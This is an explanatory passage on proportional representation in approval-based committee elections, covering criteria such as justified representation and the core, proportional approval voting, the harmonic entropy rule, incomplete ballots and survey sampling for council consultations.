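A council that chooses several options at once can represent more than one side. In the earlier example, 100 participants choose ten comments, and blocs of 51 and 49 approve entirely different ones. Approval counting gives all ten places to the larger bloc, although the smaller bloc makes up four full quotas. Missing information does not cause this result, since every ballot is complete.

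Three criteria define what such a group can claim. In general form, for n voters and k seats, they are:

- **Justified representation (JR).** If at least n/k voters all approve the same option, at least one of them approves a chosen option.
- **Extended justified representation (EJR).** For every whole number ℓ, if at least ℓn/k voters all approve the same ℓ options, at least one of them approves ℓ or more chosen options.
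- **The core.** No group S can name a set T of options that it can afford, meaning |S| ≥ |T| × n/k, and in which every member approves more options than in the chosen committee.

The table applies them to the two blocs.

| Comments for the 51 / for the 49 | JR | EJR | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | fails | fails | fails |
| 9 / 1 | passes | fails | fails |
| 7 / 3 | passes | fails | fails |
| 6 / 4 | passes | passes | passes |
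| 5 / 5 | passes | passes | passes |
| 4 / 6 | passes | fails | fails |

EJR promises ℓ comments to only one member of the group, but it is stronger than this suggests because it also applies to every large enough part of the group. Suppose the 49 agreed on four comments but differed on others. If 40 of them each approved fewer than four of the chosen comments, the selection would violate EJR for those 40 alone. So at most 39 members can have fewer than four. By the same reasoning, at most 29 can have fewer than three, at most 19 fewer than two, and at most nine none.

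The size of the quota also affects which selections pass. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, study the smaller Droop quota, which Australia, Ireland and Malta use for ranked ballots in national elections. With this quota, a group can claim ℓ seats if it has more than ℓn/(k+1) members. Five seats then require more than 45.5 people, so each bloc is entitled to five comments and only the even split passes. The two quotas differ most when there is a single seat. With the usual quota, JR then applies only if all voters approve the same option, while the Droop version applies whenever a majority does.

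### Groups that agree only in part

In the two-bloc example, EJR and the core allow the same splits because everyone in a bloc has the same ballot. The two conditions can differ when members of a group have only some options in common. Suppose 40 people vote on ten comments and the council will read eight, so the quota is five people.

| Voters | Comments they approve |
|---|---|
| 20 drivers | six about parking |
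| 10 cyclists | two about speed limits, one about bike racks |
| 10 pedestrians | the same two about speed limits, one about a crossing |

Suppose the council picks all six parking comments and both speed comments. This committee satisfies EJR. The cyclists and pedestrians together make up four quotas, but they agree on only two comments, and the council has chosen both. The cyclists alone agree on three comments, but they make up only two quotas, so EJR entitles them to two.

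However, the committee is not in the core. The cyclists and pedestrians are half the voters, so they are entitled to four of the eight places. If they used those places for the two speed comments, the bike-rack comment and the crossing comment, each of them would approve of three selected comments instead of two.

This committee also fails an intermediate criterion, full justified representation (FJR). Under FJR, a group can claim ℓ options if its size entitles it to some set of options in which each member approves at least ℓ, even if members approve different ones. At least one member must then approve ℓ or more chosen options. The core implies FJR, because any group with an unmet FJR claim could object under the core. Casey and Elkind also describe EJR+, a different strengthening of EJR under which a group of ℓ quotas needs to agree on only one option, provided the council has not chosen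 it.

### Proportional approval voting

The Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed proportional approval voting (PAV) in 1895. A voter who approves u of the options in a committee adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/u to its score, and the committee with the highest score wins. The first comment a voter approves of thus adds more to the score than the fifth. With the two blocs of 51 and 49 voters, PAV selects five comments for each. Replacing the smaller bloc's fifth comment with a sixth for the larger bloc would add 51/6 = 8.5 to the score but subtract 49/5 = 9.8.

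The proof that PAV always meets EJR relies on swapping one option in the committee for another. Suppose a PAV committee violates EJR. Then there is a group of at least ℓn/k voters who all approve the same ℓ options, but each approves at most ℓ − 1 options in the committee, so at least one of the shared options is missing from it. Adding that option raises each of these voters' scores by at least 1/ℓ, and the total score by at least n/k.

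The committee now has k + 1 options, one too many. Removing an option would lower the score by 1/u for each of its supporters who approves u members of the enlarged committee. Over all the members such a voter approves, these losses add up to u × 1/u = 1, so the losses for all k + 1 options sum to at most n. Removing the option with the smallest loss therefore lowers the score by at most n/(k + 1), which is less than the n/k gained. The swap raises the score, which contradicts the assumption that the original committee had the highest score.

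This argument relies on a single missing option that the whole group supports, and the cyclists and pedestrians have no such option. Adding the bike-rack comment benefits only the ten cyclists, each of whom already has two comments, so the score rises by 10/3. Removing a parking comment lowers the score by 1/6 for each of the 20 drivers, which is also 10/3. PAV therefore ranks the committee with six parking comments equal to one with five parking comments and the bike-rack comment, although only the second is in the core. Becker and colleagues give a four-voter version of this example and show that PAV prevents any objection made up entirely of unchosen options. The objection here succeeds because the group keeps the two speed comments and counts them against its members' combined share of the committee.

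Peters (2025) proved in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* that PAV always selects a core committee when there are at most seven seats. With eight seats, at least one of the tied winners is in the core. Finding a PAV winner is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. But one can start with any committee and keep making swaps that raise the PAV score by at least 1/k². Casey and Elkind show that this method is fast and meets EJR+ even with the Droop quota.

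### Approximating the core

For almost a decade after researchers proposed the core as a criterion for committees in 2016, nobody knew whether every election has a committee that meets it. Researchers therefore looked for committees that nearly meet it. One approach counts an objection only if every member of the objecting group would gain by more than some factor, and PAV achieves a factor of 2. Another approach requires the objecting group to be larger by some factor, and *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (2019) shows that PAV guarantees no useful factor in this case.

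*Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019) gave the first constant-factor bound on group size. It starts with a stable lottery over committees, related to the lotteries in the previous section, and turns it into a single committee. A group that wants to replace this committee with a set of t options must then be at least 32 times the usual size of t quotas. For approval ballots, the factor is 16.

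Gao, Sun and Vondrák (2025), in *Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections*, reduced the factor to 3.65. They start with a fractional committee, which can include part of an option, such as half. Economists have long known how to find fractional committees in the core by giving each voter personal prices for the options, an arrangement called a Lindahl equilibrium. Gao and colleagues then draw a committee at random, basing each option's chance of inclusion on its fraction. The draws are negatively correlated, so including some options makes others less likely. This limits how much the final committee differs from the fractional one.

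In 2026, Jianan Lin and Chenhao Wang proved a factor of 2 for a much simpler method, Phragmén's sequential rule. Voters earn money at a steady rate, and the supporters of an option buy it as soon as they have enough together.

These factors make a large difference to the bloc of 49.

| Factor | People needed to claim one of ten places | Comments guaranteed to the 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the core) | 10 | 4 |
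| 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 3.65 | 36.5 | 1 |
| 16 | 160 | 0 |
| 32 | 320 | 0 |

With only ten places, a factor of 16 or 32 gives no protection, because even all 100 participants would be too few to object. The early results mattered because the factor did not grow with the number of voters or seats, which suggested that the core itself might be achievable.

### Exact results for special cases

Other researchers proved that an exact core committee exists in some kinds of elections. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* proved it for three seats, and Peters proved it for up to eight seats or up to 15 candidates. *The Deterministic Hare Core Is Nonempty for Nine-Seat Approval Elections* (2026) extended the result to nine seats. *Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains* (2021) found core committees when the ballots have a suitable one-dimensional structure, similar to the line of policies on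 which single-peaked voters agree.

Many voters may also submit only a few different ballots. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types*, proved that a core committee exists if voters submit at most seven different ballots. PAV can't be used to prove this, because it can select a committee outside the core even with only three voters and 18 seats. They instead round a fractional committee from the core. If a voter gets 2.6 approved options from the fractional committee and at least two from the rounded one, the voter would join an objection to the rounded committee only if it gave them at least three, which is also more than 2.6. Any group that could object to the rounded committee could therefore also object to the fractional one, which is impossible because the fractional committee is in the core.

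Such rounding always works with at most five different ballots, but it can fail with six voters. For example, suppose the voters are the corners of two separate triangles, each side is an option that the voters at its two ends approve, and the committee has three seats. Taking half of each of the six sides gives every voter a total of exactly one approved option. Three whole sides cannot do this, because at least two of them must come from the same triangle and share a corner, so the three sides reach at most five of the six voters.

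The solution leaves one voter with nothing. That voter has only half a quota and so cannot object alone, and the prices behind the fractional committee rule out a joint objection. For seven voters, the researchers used a computer to list 54,985 basic cases in which rounding fails, and showed that a core committee still exists in every one. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) extended the result to eight voters with equal weights by a related method. The number of cases grows so quickly that this approach was unlikely to settle the general question.

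### The core is never empty

In September 2026 Becker and colleagues proved that every approval-based committee election has a committee in the core, for any number of voters (n), options and seats (k). The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof during a long session with the researchers, who had first asked it for a better approximation. The proof assistant Lean, which checks every step, has verified that a core committee exists with the usual quota of n/k.

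The proof treats seats as something voters buy. Each voter has a budget of 1, and a seat costs one quota, q = n/k. A committee is in the core if voters can divide their budgets in a way that meets four conditions:

- **P1.** Each voter divides the budget among the chosen options they approve and a reserve that they do not spend.
- **P2.** A voter's reserve is at least as large as any of their payments.
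- **P3.** For each option that is not in the committee, the reserves of its supporters add up to less than q.
- **P4.** No chosen option receives more than q.

P3 means that the supporters of an option that was not selected cannot afford it with their remaining money. P4 means that nobody has to help pay more than the full price of a popular option.

In the example with cyclists, pedestrians and drivers, suppose the council chooses five parking comments, both speed comments and the bike-rack comment. The price of a seat is 5, and the following payments work.

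| | Reserve | Each speed comment | Bike-rack comment | Each of five parking comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cyclist | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | – |
| One pedestrian | 1/3 | 1/3 | – | – |
| One driver | 1/6 | – | – | 1/6 |
| Received from everyone | – | 5 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Each row adds up to 1 when the two speed comments and the five parking comments are counted separately. No payment exceeds the reserve of the person who makes it, and no comment receives more than 5. The supporters of the crossing comment have 10 × 1/3 = 3.33 in reserve, and those of the sixth parking comment have 20 × 1/6 = 3.33. Neither group has enough for another comment, so this committee is in the core.

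No such payments exist for the committee with six parking comments and two speed comments. The cyclists and pedestrians have a total budget of 20 and can spend at most 5 on each speed comment, so they have at least 10 left. At least one of the two groups therefore has 5 or more left, which is enough to buy the bike-rack comment or the crossing comment.

To see why the four conditions prevent every objection, suppose a group S proposes a set T that all its members prefer. Let each member keep their old payment for any option in T that was already in the committee, and pay an amount equal to their whole reserve for each new option they approve. Every member approves more options in T than in the committee, so we can match each approved option that T drops with a different new option the member approves, and at least one new option is left over. By P2, the payment for each matched new option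 is at least the old payment for the dropped one. The payment for a leftover option equals the member's original reserve. Each member therefore pays at least 1, and the group pays at least |S| in total.

But each option in T that was already in the committee receives at most q, by P4, and each new option receives less than q, by P3. Since T contains at least one new option, the total is less than q|T|. So |S| is less than q|T|, which means the group is too small for its proposal.

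Suitable payments can also be public evidence that a committee is fair. Checking directly whether a committee is in the core is computationally hard because there are so many possible groups and proposals. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, quickly finds a list of suitable payments if one exists, and anyone can check the list with simple addition. But a committee without such payments may still be in the core, because payments exist only if the committee also withstands fractional objections, in which voters can take part partially and propose fractions of options. The theorem guarantees that a committee meeting this stronger condition exists.

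### The harmonic entropy rule

If each voter divides the budget equally among the reserve and the chosen options they approve, PAV winners always satisfy P1, P2 and P3 but can violate P4. In the committee with six parking comments, equal division would make each cyclist and pedestrian give 1/3 to each speed comment, so each of these comments would receive 6.67 instead of 5.

The new rule, the harmonic entropy rule, therefore chooses a committee and its payments together. It considers only payments that meet P1, P2 and P4, and gives higher scores to voters whose budgets are divided more evenly. If a voter's reserve and u payments are all equal, the score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u, as in PAV. If they are unequal, one trims the largest shares to a common level to create an additional share, and repeats this until all shares are equal. The score is the PAV score for that equal division, minus the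 sum of the largest shares found before each step, counting one per step.

For example, suppose a pedestrian keeps 1/2 in reserve and puts 1/4 toward each of two comments. Reducing the reserve to 1/4 creates a fourth share of 1/4, so one step is enough. The score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) − 1/2 = 1.33, compared with 1.5 for three equal shares.

The table compares three committees for the 40 voters, using the best payments for each.

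| Committee | PAV score | Harmonic entropy | In the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six parking, two speed | 79.0 | 75.7 | no |
| Five parking, two speed, bike racks | 79.0 | 77.9 | yes |
| Four parking, two speed, bike racks, crossing | 78.3 | 78.3 | yes |

The harmonic entropy rule selects the last committee, which gives the drivers four comments and the other half of the voters the four comments they would have proposed.

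The swap argument still works with this scoring. Suppose the supporters of a missing option had reserves of at least q, which would violate P3. Adding that option would raise the total score by at least q. To find an option to remove, let voters spend their reserves on the enlarged committee as far as P4 allows. They have only n to spend on k + 1 options, so at least one option receives n/(k+1) or less, and removing it lowers the score by at most that much. Since n/(k+1) is less than q, the swap would improve on the best committee, which is impossible. The winner therefore meets all four conditions.

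Finding the committee with the highest score is NP-hard, but the proof requires only that no single swap improves the score by much. Becker and colleagues use this to design a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the election's size. It starts with any committee and makes swaps that raise the score by at least n/(2k(k+1)) until none remain. For ten seats it needs at most 644 swaps, however many people vote, although each round may require solving a linear program for every possible swap. The same method finds committees that meet the core with the Droop quota.

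The fast algorithm's swaps may lead to a committee that is not Pareto optimal, meaning that another committee would be better for someone without being worse for anyone. The committee with the highest score is Pareto optimal. Becker and colleagues cite a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee both Pareto optimality and even JR, unless P = NP. A council that wants a proportional committee may therefore have to give up Pareto optimality or accept a slower computation.

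### Utilities, rankings and costs

The theorem depends on approval ballots, under which a voter judges an outcome by how many of its options they approve. Suppose two villages each have three residents and three possible projects, and the council will fund three of the six projects. Residents care only about their own village's projects, and their utilities for those projects form a Condorcet cycle.

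| | Project a | Project b | Project c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Resident 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Resident 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

At least one village gets no more than one project. If that project is a, residents 2 and 3 both prefer c. They make up one quota, 6/3 = 2, which entitles them to one project, so they have a valid objection. Two residents can object in the same way if the village gets only b or c, and objecting is even easier if it gets no project. The core is therefore empty. It is also empty for ranked ballots if people rank their own village's projects in this order, above all those of the other village, and judge a committee by the project in it that they rank highest.

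Approval ballots remove this particular problem. If each resident approved the two projects that give them positive utility, resident 3 would approve both a and c and would gain nothing from replacing one with the other.

The evidence is less complete for projects with unequal costs. Baharav, de Raaij and Totschnig (2026) note in *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* that the core can be empty when people also have different utilities for different projects. For approval ballots alone, the earlier work on seven voter types gives an example where rounding fails when costs differ, but this does not show that the core is empty. The new theorem does not cover unequal costs, which matter to cities that let residents vote on projects as different in cost as a bridge and a bench from the same budget.

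Weaker guarantees still hold in these settings. The factor of 32 for group size applies to ranked ballots and utilities as well as approvals. Baharav and colleagues also report that a committee satisfying FJR always exists, even with unequal costs and utilities. But they prove that finding one is NP-hard even if all options cost the same and utilities are whole numbers from 0 to 5.

Even with approval ballots, the core rules out only objections that benefit every member of a group. A stricter version also rules out objections that benefit at least one member and harm none, but sometimes no committee satisfies it. For example, suppose four voters each approve a different option and the committee has two seats. Any committee leaves at least two voters with nothing, and together those two are entitled to one seat. Giving that seat to an option one of them approves would benefit that voter and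 leave the other no worse off.

### Limits on over-representation

These criteria set minimum levels of representation but no maximum. In *Beyond Lower Quota*, Baychkov, Lackner and colleagues (2026) simulate two groups of 50 voters who choose ten options together. One group has ten nearby options, so its members all approve the same ones, while the other group's approvals are spread over 90 options. On average, PAV gives the diverse group only 3.5 of the ten places, because its members agree on too little to form large groups with a claim to representation. A variant of PAV that weights a voter's successive approved options by 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on gives the diverse group 4.9 places. A group could exploit PAV in the same way by agreeing to approve the same ten options.

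Baychkov and colleagues propose a cap on representation called justified upper quota. A chosen option's supporters are over-represented if each of them approves more chosen options than the group's number of quotas, rounded up. The cap forbids this if the council could replace that option with one supported by another group whose members would all stay within their own limit.

The cap conflicts with FJR, and therefore with the core. Baychkov and colleagues prove this using an example with 20 voters and ten seats, so a quota is two voters. Twelve voters form three teams of four. Each pair of teams approves one option in common, and each team also approves one option of its own. The other eight voters each approve one option that nobody else approves.

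The twelve make up six quotas, so they can propose all six of their options, of which each member approves three. FJR therefore requires that at least one of them approve three chosen options, which means the committee must include all three options of some team. That team's four members make up only two quotas, so the supporters of the team's own option are over the cap. At most seven places remain for the eight single voters, so at least one of them gets nothing. The cap requires the committee to replace the team's own option with that voter's option, but FJR forbids this.

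The conflict arises because the two criteria count shared options differently. Under the core, teams that both approve an option can split the seat it takes up between their shares, so each team can get more than two options it approves. The cap counts every approved option in full for each team, even if half of the seat comes from another team's share. Counting in full is more reasonable if the concern is how much influence a group has over the committee, while splitting is more reasonable if the concern is whether groups have used up their share of the seats.

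A council that wants a cap can still have some minimum guarantees. Baychkov and colleagues describe a rule that satisfies both the cap and JR. If the council leaves some seats empty, it can satisfy both the cap and EJR+, but it is not known whether a full committee can always do so.

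## What follows from partly filled ballots

The guarantees for committees assume complete ballots. Suppose some votes are missing and the council has to decide without asking anyone for more information. *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (Konczak and Lang, 2005) describes three ways to proceed. The council can consider every way the ballots could be completed, pick one completion that seems plausible, or use a rule written for incomplete ballots. Considering every completion makes most sense when people have preferences that the council hasn't learned.

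An option is a possible winner if it wins in at least one way of completing the ballots, and a necessary winner if it wins in all of them. As more votes arrive, options can drop out of the set of possible winners but never return.

### A count with thirty votes missing

Suppose 100 people vote by plurality and 70 votes are in.

| Option | Votes so far | Most votes it can reach | Largest possible shortfall behind the winner |
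|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 60 |

A is not a necessary winner, because B would win by 50 to 40 if all 30 missing votes went to B. C can at best tie with A, by getting all 30. Five more votes would guarantee A at least a tie, because B could then reach at most 45.

This reasoning requires a fixed list of voters. Lang points out that all-or-nothing notions stop making sense when the number of voters is unknown. They are also of little use when most of the information is missing. If each participant has ranked only a few of 197 comments, nearly every comment is a possible winner.

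One response is to count the completions in which each option wins. In the example, B wins outright in fewer than one in a million completions. But giving every completion equal weight assumes that the missing people choose independently and at random. If they are 30 drivers who all want B, B wins.

### Why possible winners are hard to find

People may also have ranked some options and not others. Comparing an option's best possible score with each rival's worst possible score can then wrongly suggest that the option could still win, because the rivals may not all be able to get their worst scores at once. Suppose that after 21 complete Borda ballots, C has 23 points and A and B have 20 each. Three more people rank C last but have not said whether they prefer A or B. Either A or B could gain only three points and tie with C, but the three ballots give them nine points in total, so one of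 them must finish with at least 25 and C cannot win.

With many options, such conflicts make the problem computationally hard. Xia and Conitzer classified the common rules in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*. In the table, "hard" means no known algorithm is fast in every case.

| Rule | Can this option win? | Must this option win? |
|---|---|---|
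| Plurality, negative plurality | fast | fast |
| Borda, or one point for each of a voter's top k options (k at least 2) | hard | fast |
| Copeland, single transferable vote | hard | hard |

The hardness proof for rules like Borda constructs an election in which one option can win only if a strong rival moves down on enough ballots. Each time the rival moves down, three other options move up, and the first option loses if any of them moves up twice. Completing the ballots so that the first option wins therefore means choosing triples that cover all the other options without overlapping, which is a well-known hard problem.

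Under Borda, checking whether A must win is easier than checking whether C can win. A is not certain to win if even one rival can beat it, so it is enough to test each rival separately, filling in each ballot in the way that most helps that rival against A. Showing that C can win requires a single completion of the ballots in which no rival beats C.

Finding possible winners can be hard even when very little information is missing. Dey and Misra (2016) show in *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information* that two unknown comparisons per ballot are enough to make it hard under Borda, and one is enough under Copeland if a tie counts as half a win. The problem is still hard when each person fully ranks the options they know and leaves out the rest, according to *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (2025).

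These results concern elections with many options. If the number of options is fixed and all votes count equally, fast algorithms can answer both questions for any rule whose winner is quick to compute. The council can therefore check its three street policies under all the rules in the table, but it may not be able to do so for 197 comments.

The council should also keep the ballots, not just the majority totals. In *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009) give an example with a single voter who prefers A to B and has not yet placed C. B cannot win a knockout contest, because C would have to beat A and then lose to B, and no ranking that puts A above B allows this. The majority totals alone do not rule out a win for B.

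### Minimising the largest shortfall

Possible and necessary winners don't tell the council what to choose when several options can still win. In 2011, Lu and Boutilier proposed minimax regret in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*. An option's regret is how far its score falls behind the winner's in the worst completion, and the council picks the option with the lowest regret. In the plurality count, A would fall 10 votes short if all the missing votes went to B, while B would fall 50 short if they all went to A, so the council should choose A. The lowest regret is zero exactly when some option wins or ties for first in every completion.

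For Borda and other rules that add up points from each ballot, this choice is fast to compute even though finding possible winners is hard. The algorithm compares options in pairs and completes each ballot separately. Lu and Boutilier also use regret to decide which question to ask next, which is useful when the council can still consult people.

The option with the lowest regret may be one that cannot win. In a simplified version of an example from Lu and Boutilier, ten people accept closure and one-way, and ten accept one-way and no change. Another 21 accept either closure or no change, but not both, and the council doesn't know which. One-way has 20 approvals. Closure and no change have 41 between them, so one of the two has at least 21 and beats one-way. But either closure or no change could trail the winner by 21 approvals, while one-way can trail by at most 11.

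Lu and Boutilier do not regard this as a problem, and it isn't one for a council that wants to avoid a bad mistake. It is harder to defend if the law requires the council to appoint the winner of the vote. Regret is also measured in the voting rule's own points, so a shortfall of ten votes under plurality doesn't measure how much those ten people lose.

### Representation in every completion

The same approach applies to fairness criteria. Imber, Israel and colleagues (2021), in *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information*, study ballots on which each option is approved, disapproved or unknown. A committee possibly satisfies JR if it does so in at least one completion of the ballots, and necessarily does so if it satisfies JR in all of them. There may be an enormous number of completions, but checking one is enough to answer each question.

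- **Possible JR.** If a voter has not judged some chosen option, count all of that voter's unknown options as approved. For everyone else, count unknown options as disapproved.
- **Necessary JR.** Count every unknown option on the committee as disapproved and every unknown option outside it as approved.

The favourable completion works because JR is a weak requirement. Someone who approves one chosen option can't belong to a group with an unmet claim, so that person's other approvals can't cause a violation of JR. The unfavourable completion leaves as many people as possible approving none of the chosen options, and makes them agree on as many unchosen options as possible.

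For example, 100 people choose ten comments, so the quota is ten. Eighty-five people have approved at least one chosen comment and 15 have approved none. Of these 15, seven approve an unchosen comment about a pedestrian crossing, five haven't seen it and three disapprove of it. In the favourable completion, at most seven people approve the crossing comment but no chosen comment, which is fewer than the ten needed for a claim. If no other unchosen comment has more support among the 15, the committee possibly satisfies JR. In the unfavourable completion there are 12 such people, so JR is not guaranteed. If three of the five who haven't seen the crossing comment turned out to disapprove of it, at most nine of the 15 could approve it, so it could no longer cause a violation.

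But if there is another unchosen comment that none of the 15 have seen, all 15 might approve it. On a platform with many unseen comments, JR is therefore certain only if fewer than a full quota of people have approved none of the chosen comments. This condition is hard to meet when the average participant has voted on 5% of the comments.

This method does not carry over to EJR. Suppose 20 of the 100 people approve the same unchosen comment, which nobody else approves. They have not seen one of the chosen comments and disapprove of the rest. If all 20 approve the unseen comment, they make up two quotas and share two approved comments, but each approves only one chosen comment, which violates EJR. If none of them approve it, all 20 are left without a chosen comment they approve, which violates even JR. But if 11 approve it and nine don't, the 11 are too few to be owed two chosen comments and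 the nine are too few to be owed one. The favourable completion is therefore a mixture of approvals and disapprovals, and finding one can be difficult when many groups overlap.

Even with complete ballots, checking whether a committee satisfies EJR is computationally hard in general. Imber and colleagues give an algorithm that is fast when the committee size is fixed, but they leave open whether a similarly fast one exists for incomplete ballots. They show how to check quickly whether a committee wins under PAV in every completion of the ballots, again when the committee size is fixed. Since PAV winners always satisfy EJR, a committee that passes this test satisfies EJR whatever the missing votes are. The test is stricter than necessary, because a committee can satisfy EJR without winning under PAV.

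### Candidates whom the ballots leave out

JR protects groups of voters. An employer or a prize jury may also want to be fair to groups of candidates, for example by age or region. Cachel and Rundensteiner (2024) study this problem in *PreFAIR* for cases where voters rank only their top choices. They consider both which candidates make the final list and how high each group ranks on it. The goal can be equal numbers from each group or numbers proportional to each group's share of all candidates.

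Their impossibility result is that no list drawn from the ballots can be fair to a group if the ballots together name fewer of its members than fairness requires. In one of their datasets, the ballots are 17 yearly rankings of the 20 happiest countries. A list of 20 with equal representation needs four countries from each of five regions, but no African country appears in any of the rankings.

PreFAIR, the proposed method, avoids this by extending the ballots. For each voter, it averages features such as experience or test scores, but not group membership, across the candidates the voter ranked. It then adds the unranked candidates to the ballot, starting with those most similar to this average. A modified single transferable vote then fills each group's places.

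In experiments on four real datasets, PreFAIR was the only one of seven methods to achieve both kinds of fairness. It guarantees this by design, so the experiments are more informative about the alternatives and the trade-offs. In simulations where voters strongly agreed on a biased ranking, one method for complete rankings scored 0 (perfectly fair) when everyone ranked every candidate. When each voter ranked only a fifth of the candidates, it scored 1.39, the score when all the places go to one of the four groups.

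Voters generally got fewer of their top choices under PreFAIR than under the other methods. In the happiness data, with equal representation, the top half of its list included an average of 68% of each voter's highest-ranked countries. In a dataset that ranks employees by four performance measures, the figure was 26%. Cachel and Rundensteiner cannot guarantee that this loss is as small as possible. They also warn against using the method in democratic elections, where imposing extra criteria risks vote tampering.

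These figures cover only the choices voters stated, so they don't show whether PreFAIR predicts the unstated ones correctly. Its predictions may also preserve some of the original bias. For example, if voters ranked only European countries, PreFAIR gives the highest ranks among African countries to those most similar to the European ones.

### Predicting votes from similar people

The council can also fill in a person's missing vote on a comment by looking at people who voted like them on other comments. If most of those people approved the comment, the council counts the missing vote as an approval. This produces a complete profile, so the council can use any voting rule. Filling in votes this way is reasonable if, among people with similar records, those who voted on a comment hold the same views about it as those who didn't. This is plausible when the platform decides at random who sees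 which comments.

It fails when people skip a comment because of what they think of it. Suppose 100 people choose ten comments, and 18 of them have given identical answers to everything except one of the ten. All 18 approve of an unchosen comment about deliveries and disapprove of the other nine chosen ones. A popular neighbour wrote the tenth. Six of the 18 agree with it and 12 disagree, but most of the 12 would rather skip it than say so.

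| The 18 people's views of the neighbour's comment | Approve | Disapprove | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True opinions | 6 | 12 | – |
| Votes cast | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| After prediction | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The votes cast are five to one in favour, so the council counts all 12 missing votes as approvals. Only one of the 18 people then seems to approve none of the chosen comments, and on the predicted ballots the group has no objection under JR, EJR or even the core. In fact, 12 people approve none of the chosen comments, and all of them want the one about deliveries. They make up more than a quota, so the committee violates even JR.

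If skipping had nothing to do with opinion, the six votes would probably have split about two to four, and the council would have predicted disapproval and noticed the problem. Statisticians call votes like those in the example "missing not at random."

The committee may therefore meet a criterion on the predicted ballots but fail it for the actual voters. The experiments by Halpern and colleagues on Polis data are limited in the same way, because software had inferred many of the votes. Their theorem for incomplete votes does not apply here because it relies on random sampling, and the people who answer a comment are not a random sample of those who see it.

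Results that hold in every completion do not depend on why votes are missing. In the example, the unfavourable completion leaves 13 people with nothing they approve of, so JR is not guaranteed. A council that finds this test too cautious can still use predictions, but it should report how many would have to be wrong for the committee to violate the criterion. In the example, nine of the 12 predictions would have to be wrong, and 11 actually are.

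## Choosing whom and what to ask

If the council can still consult people, it can add to the ballots it has, deciding whom to approach and what to ask each person.

### How many people to ask

Suppose the council wants to know what share of a town's residents approve of a comment, to within 3 percentage points, and accepts a 5% risk of a larger error. It draws n residents at random and counts the approvals. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the sample share differs from the true share by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% with ε = 0.03 gives n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.03²), or about 2,050 people. The size of the town doesn't appear in the formula, so a sample of the same size would work for a whole country. The bound is cautious, and the usual normal approximation requires only about 1,070 people, even when opinion is evenly split.

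If each person judges many comments, the chance that at least one estimate is wrong is at most the number of comments times the chance of error for a single comment. That chance falls exponentially as the sample grows, so a small increase in the sample offsets a large increase in the number of comments. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) uses the resulting sample size, ln(2Q/δ)/(2ε²), for Q estimated shares, a margin of error ε and an accepted risk δ.

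| Comments that each person judges | People needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,050 |
| 197 | 4,985 |
| 10,000 | 7,167 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,725 |

Each doubling of the number of comments adds only 385 people to the sample. But few people would read 197 comments, let alone 10,000. If each person reads 20 of the 197, the council needs ten lists and a separate sample of 4,985 people for each, or about 50,000 people in total.

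### People who don't answer

These figures assume that everyone in the sample answers, or at least that whether people answer is unrelated to their opinion. Suppose residents are evenly split on a comment, but 60% of its supporters answer the survey and only 30% of its opponents do. Of every 100 people the council invites, 30 supporters and 15 opponents reply, so measured support is 67%. A larger sample only brings the estimate closer to 67%, although true support is 50%.

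Without any assumption about the 55 people who didn't answer, the council can conclude only that support lies between 30% and 85%. Inviting more people doesn't narrow this range. Narrowing it to 3 points either side of an estimate would require answers from at least 94% of those invited.

Following up with a random selection of the people who stayed silent is therefore better than inviting more people. Of the 55 who stayed silent, 20 (36%) are supporters. If the council gets answers from nearly everyone in the random selection, it can combine the two groups' answers in the right proportions and recover the true 50%. Weighting the existing answers takes less work. If drivers are 30% of the street's users but 10% of the respondents, the council can count each driver's answer more heavily. But this works only if the drivers who answer resemble those who don't, and it can't help if no driver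 answers.

The same problem limits guarantees of representation. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (Kehne, 2026) considers elections in which each person takes part with some probability. The guarantee then applies to a population in which each person counts in proportion to their probability of taking part. In the example above, a supporter of the comment would count twice as much as an opponent.

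### Panels that stand in for a population

Some decisions require more thought than a survey allows. A citizens' assembly brings together a few randomly selected people, pays them and gives them time to learn about the issue. But a small random panel can miss a sizeable group. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a panel of 20 has a 12% chance of including none of its members, compared with about 0.5% for a panel of 50.

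Organisers can prevent this by reserving places, though only for groups they can identify in advance. Kehne reports that most research on such panels fixes these requirements first, then makes people's chances of selection as equal as the requirements allow. Other researchers, including Brustle and co-authors, have studied plain random selection. They consider a budget division that is approximately in the core for the panel, and bound the chance that it is also in the core for the population under a somewhat weaker approximation.

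Kehne asks how many randomly chosen people must submit complete approval ballots for the council to find a committee that is fair to the whole population. To choose ten comments fairly under JR, the council must ensure that no group making up 10% of the population approves the same unchosen comment while approving none of the chosen ones. On the sampled ballots, it can always meet the stricter Droop limit of 1/11, or 9.1%, which leaves a margin of 0.9 percentage points for sampling error. With k places, the margin is 1/(k(k+1)). Because halving the error requires four times as many people, the sample has to grow roughly like k⁴.

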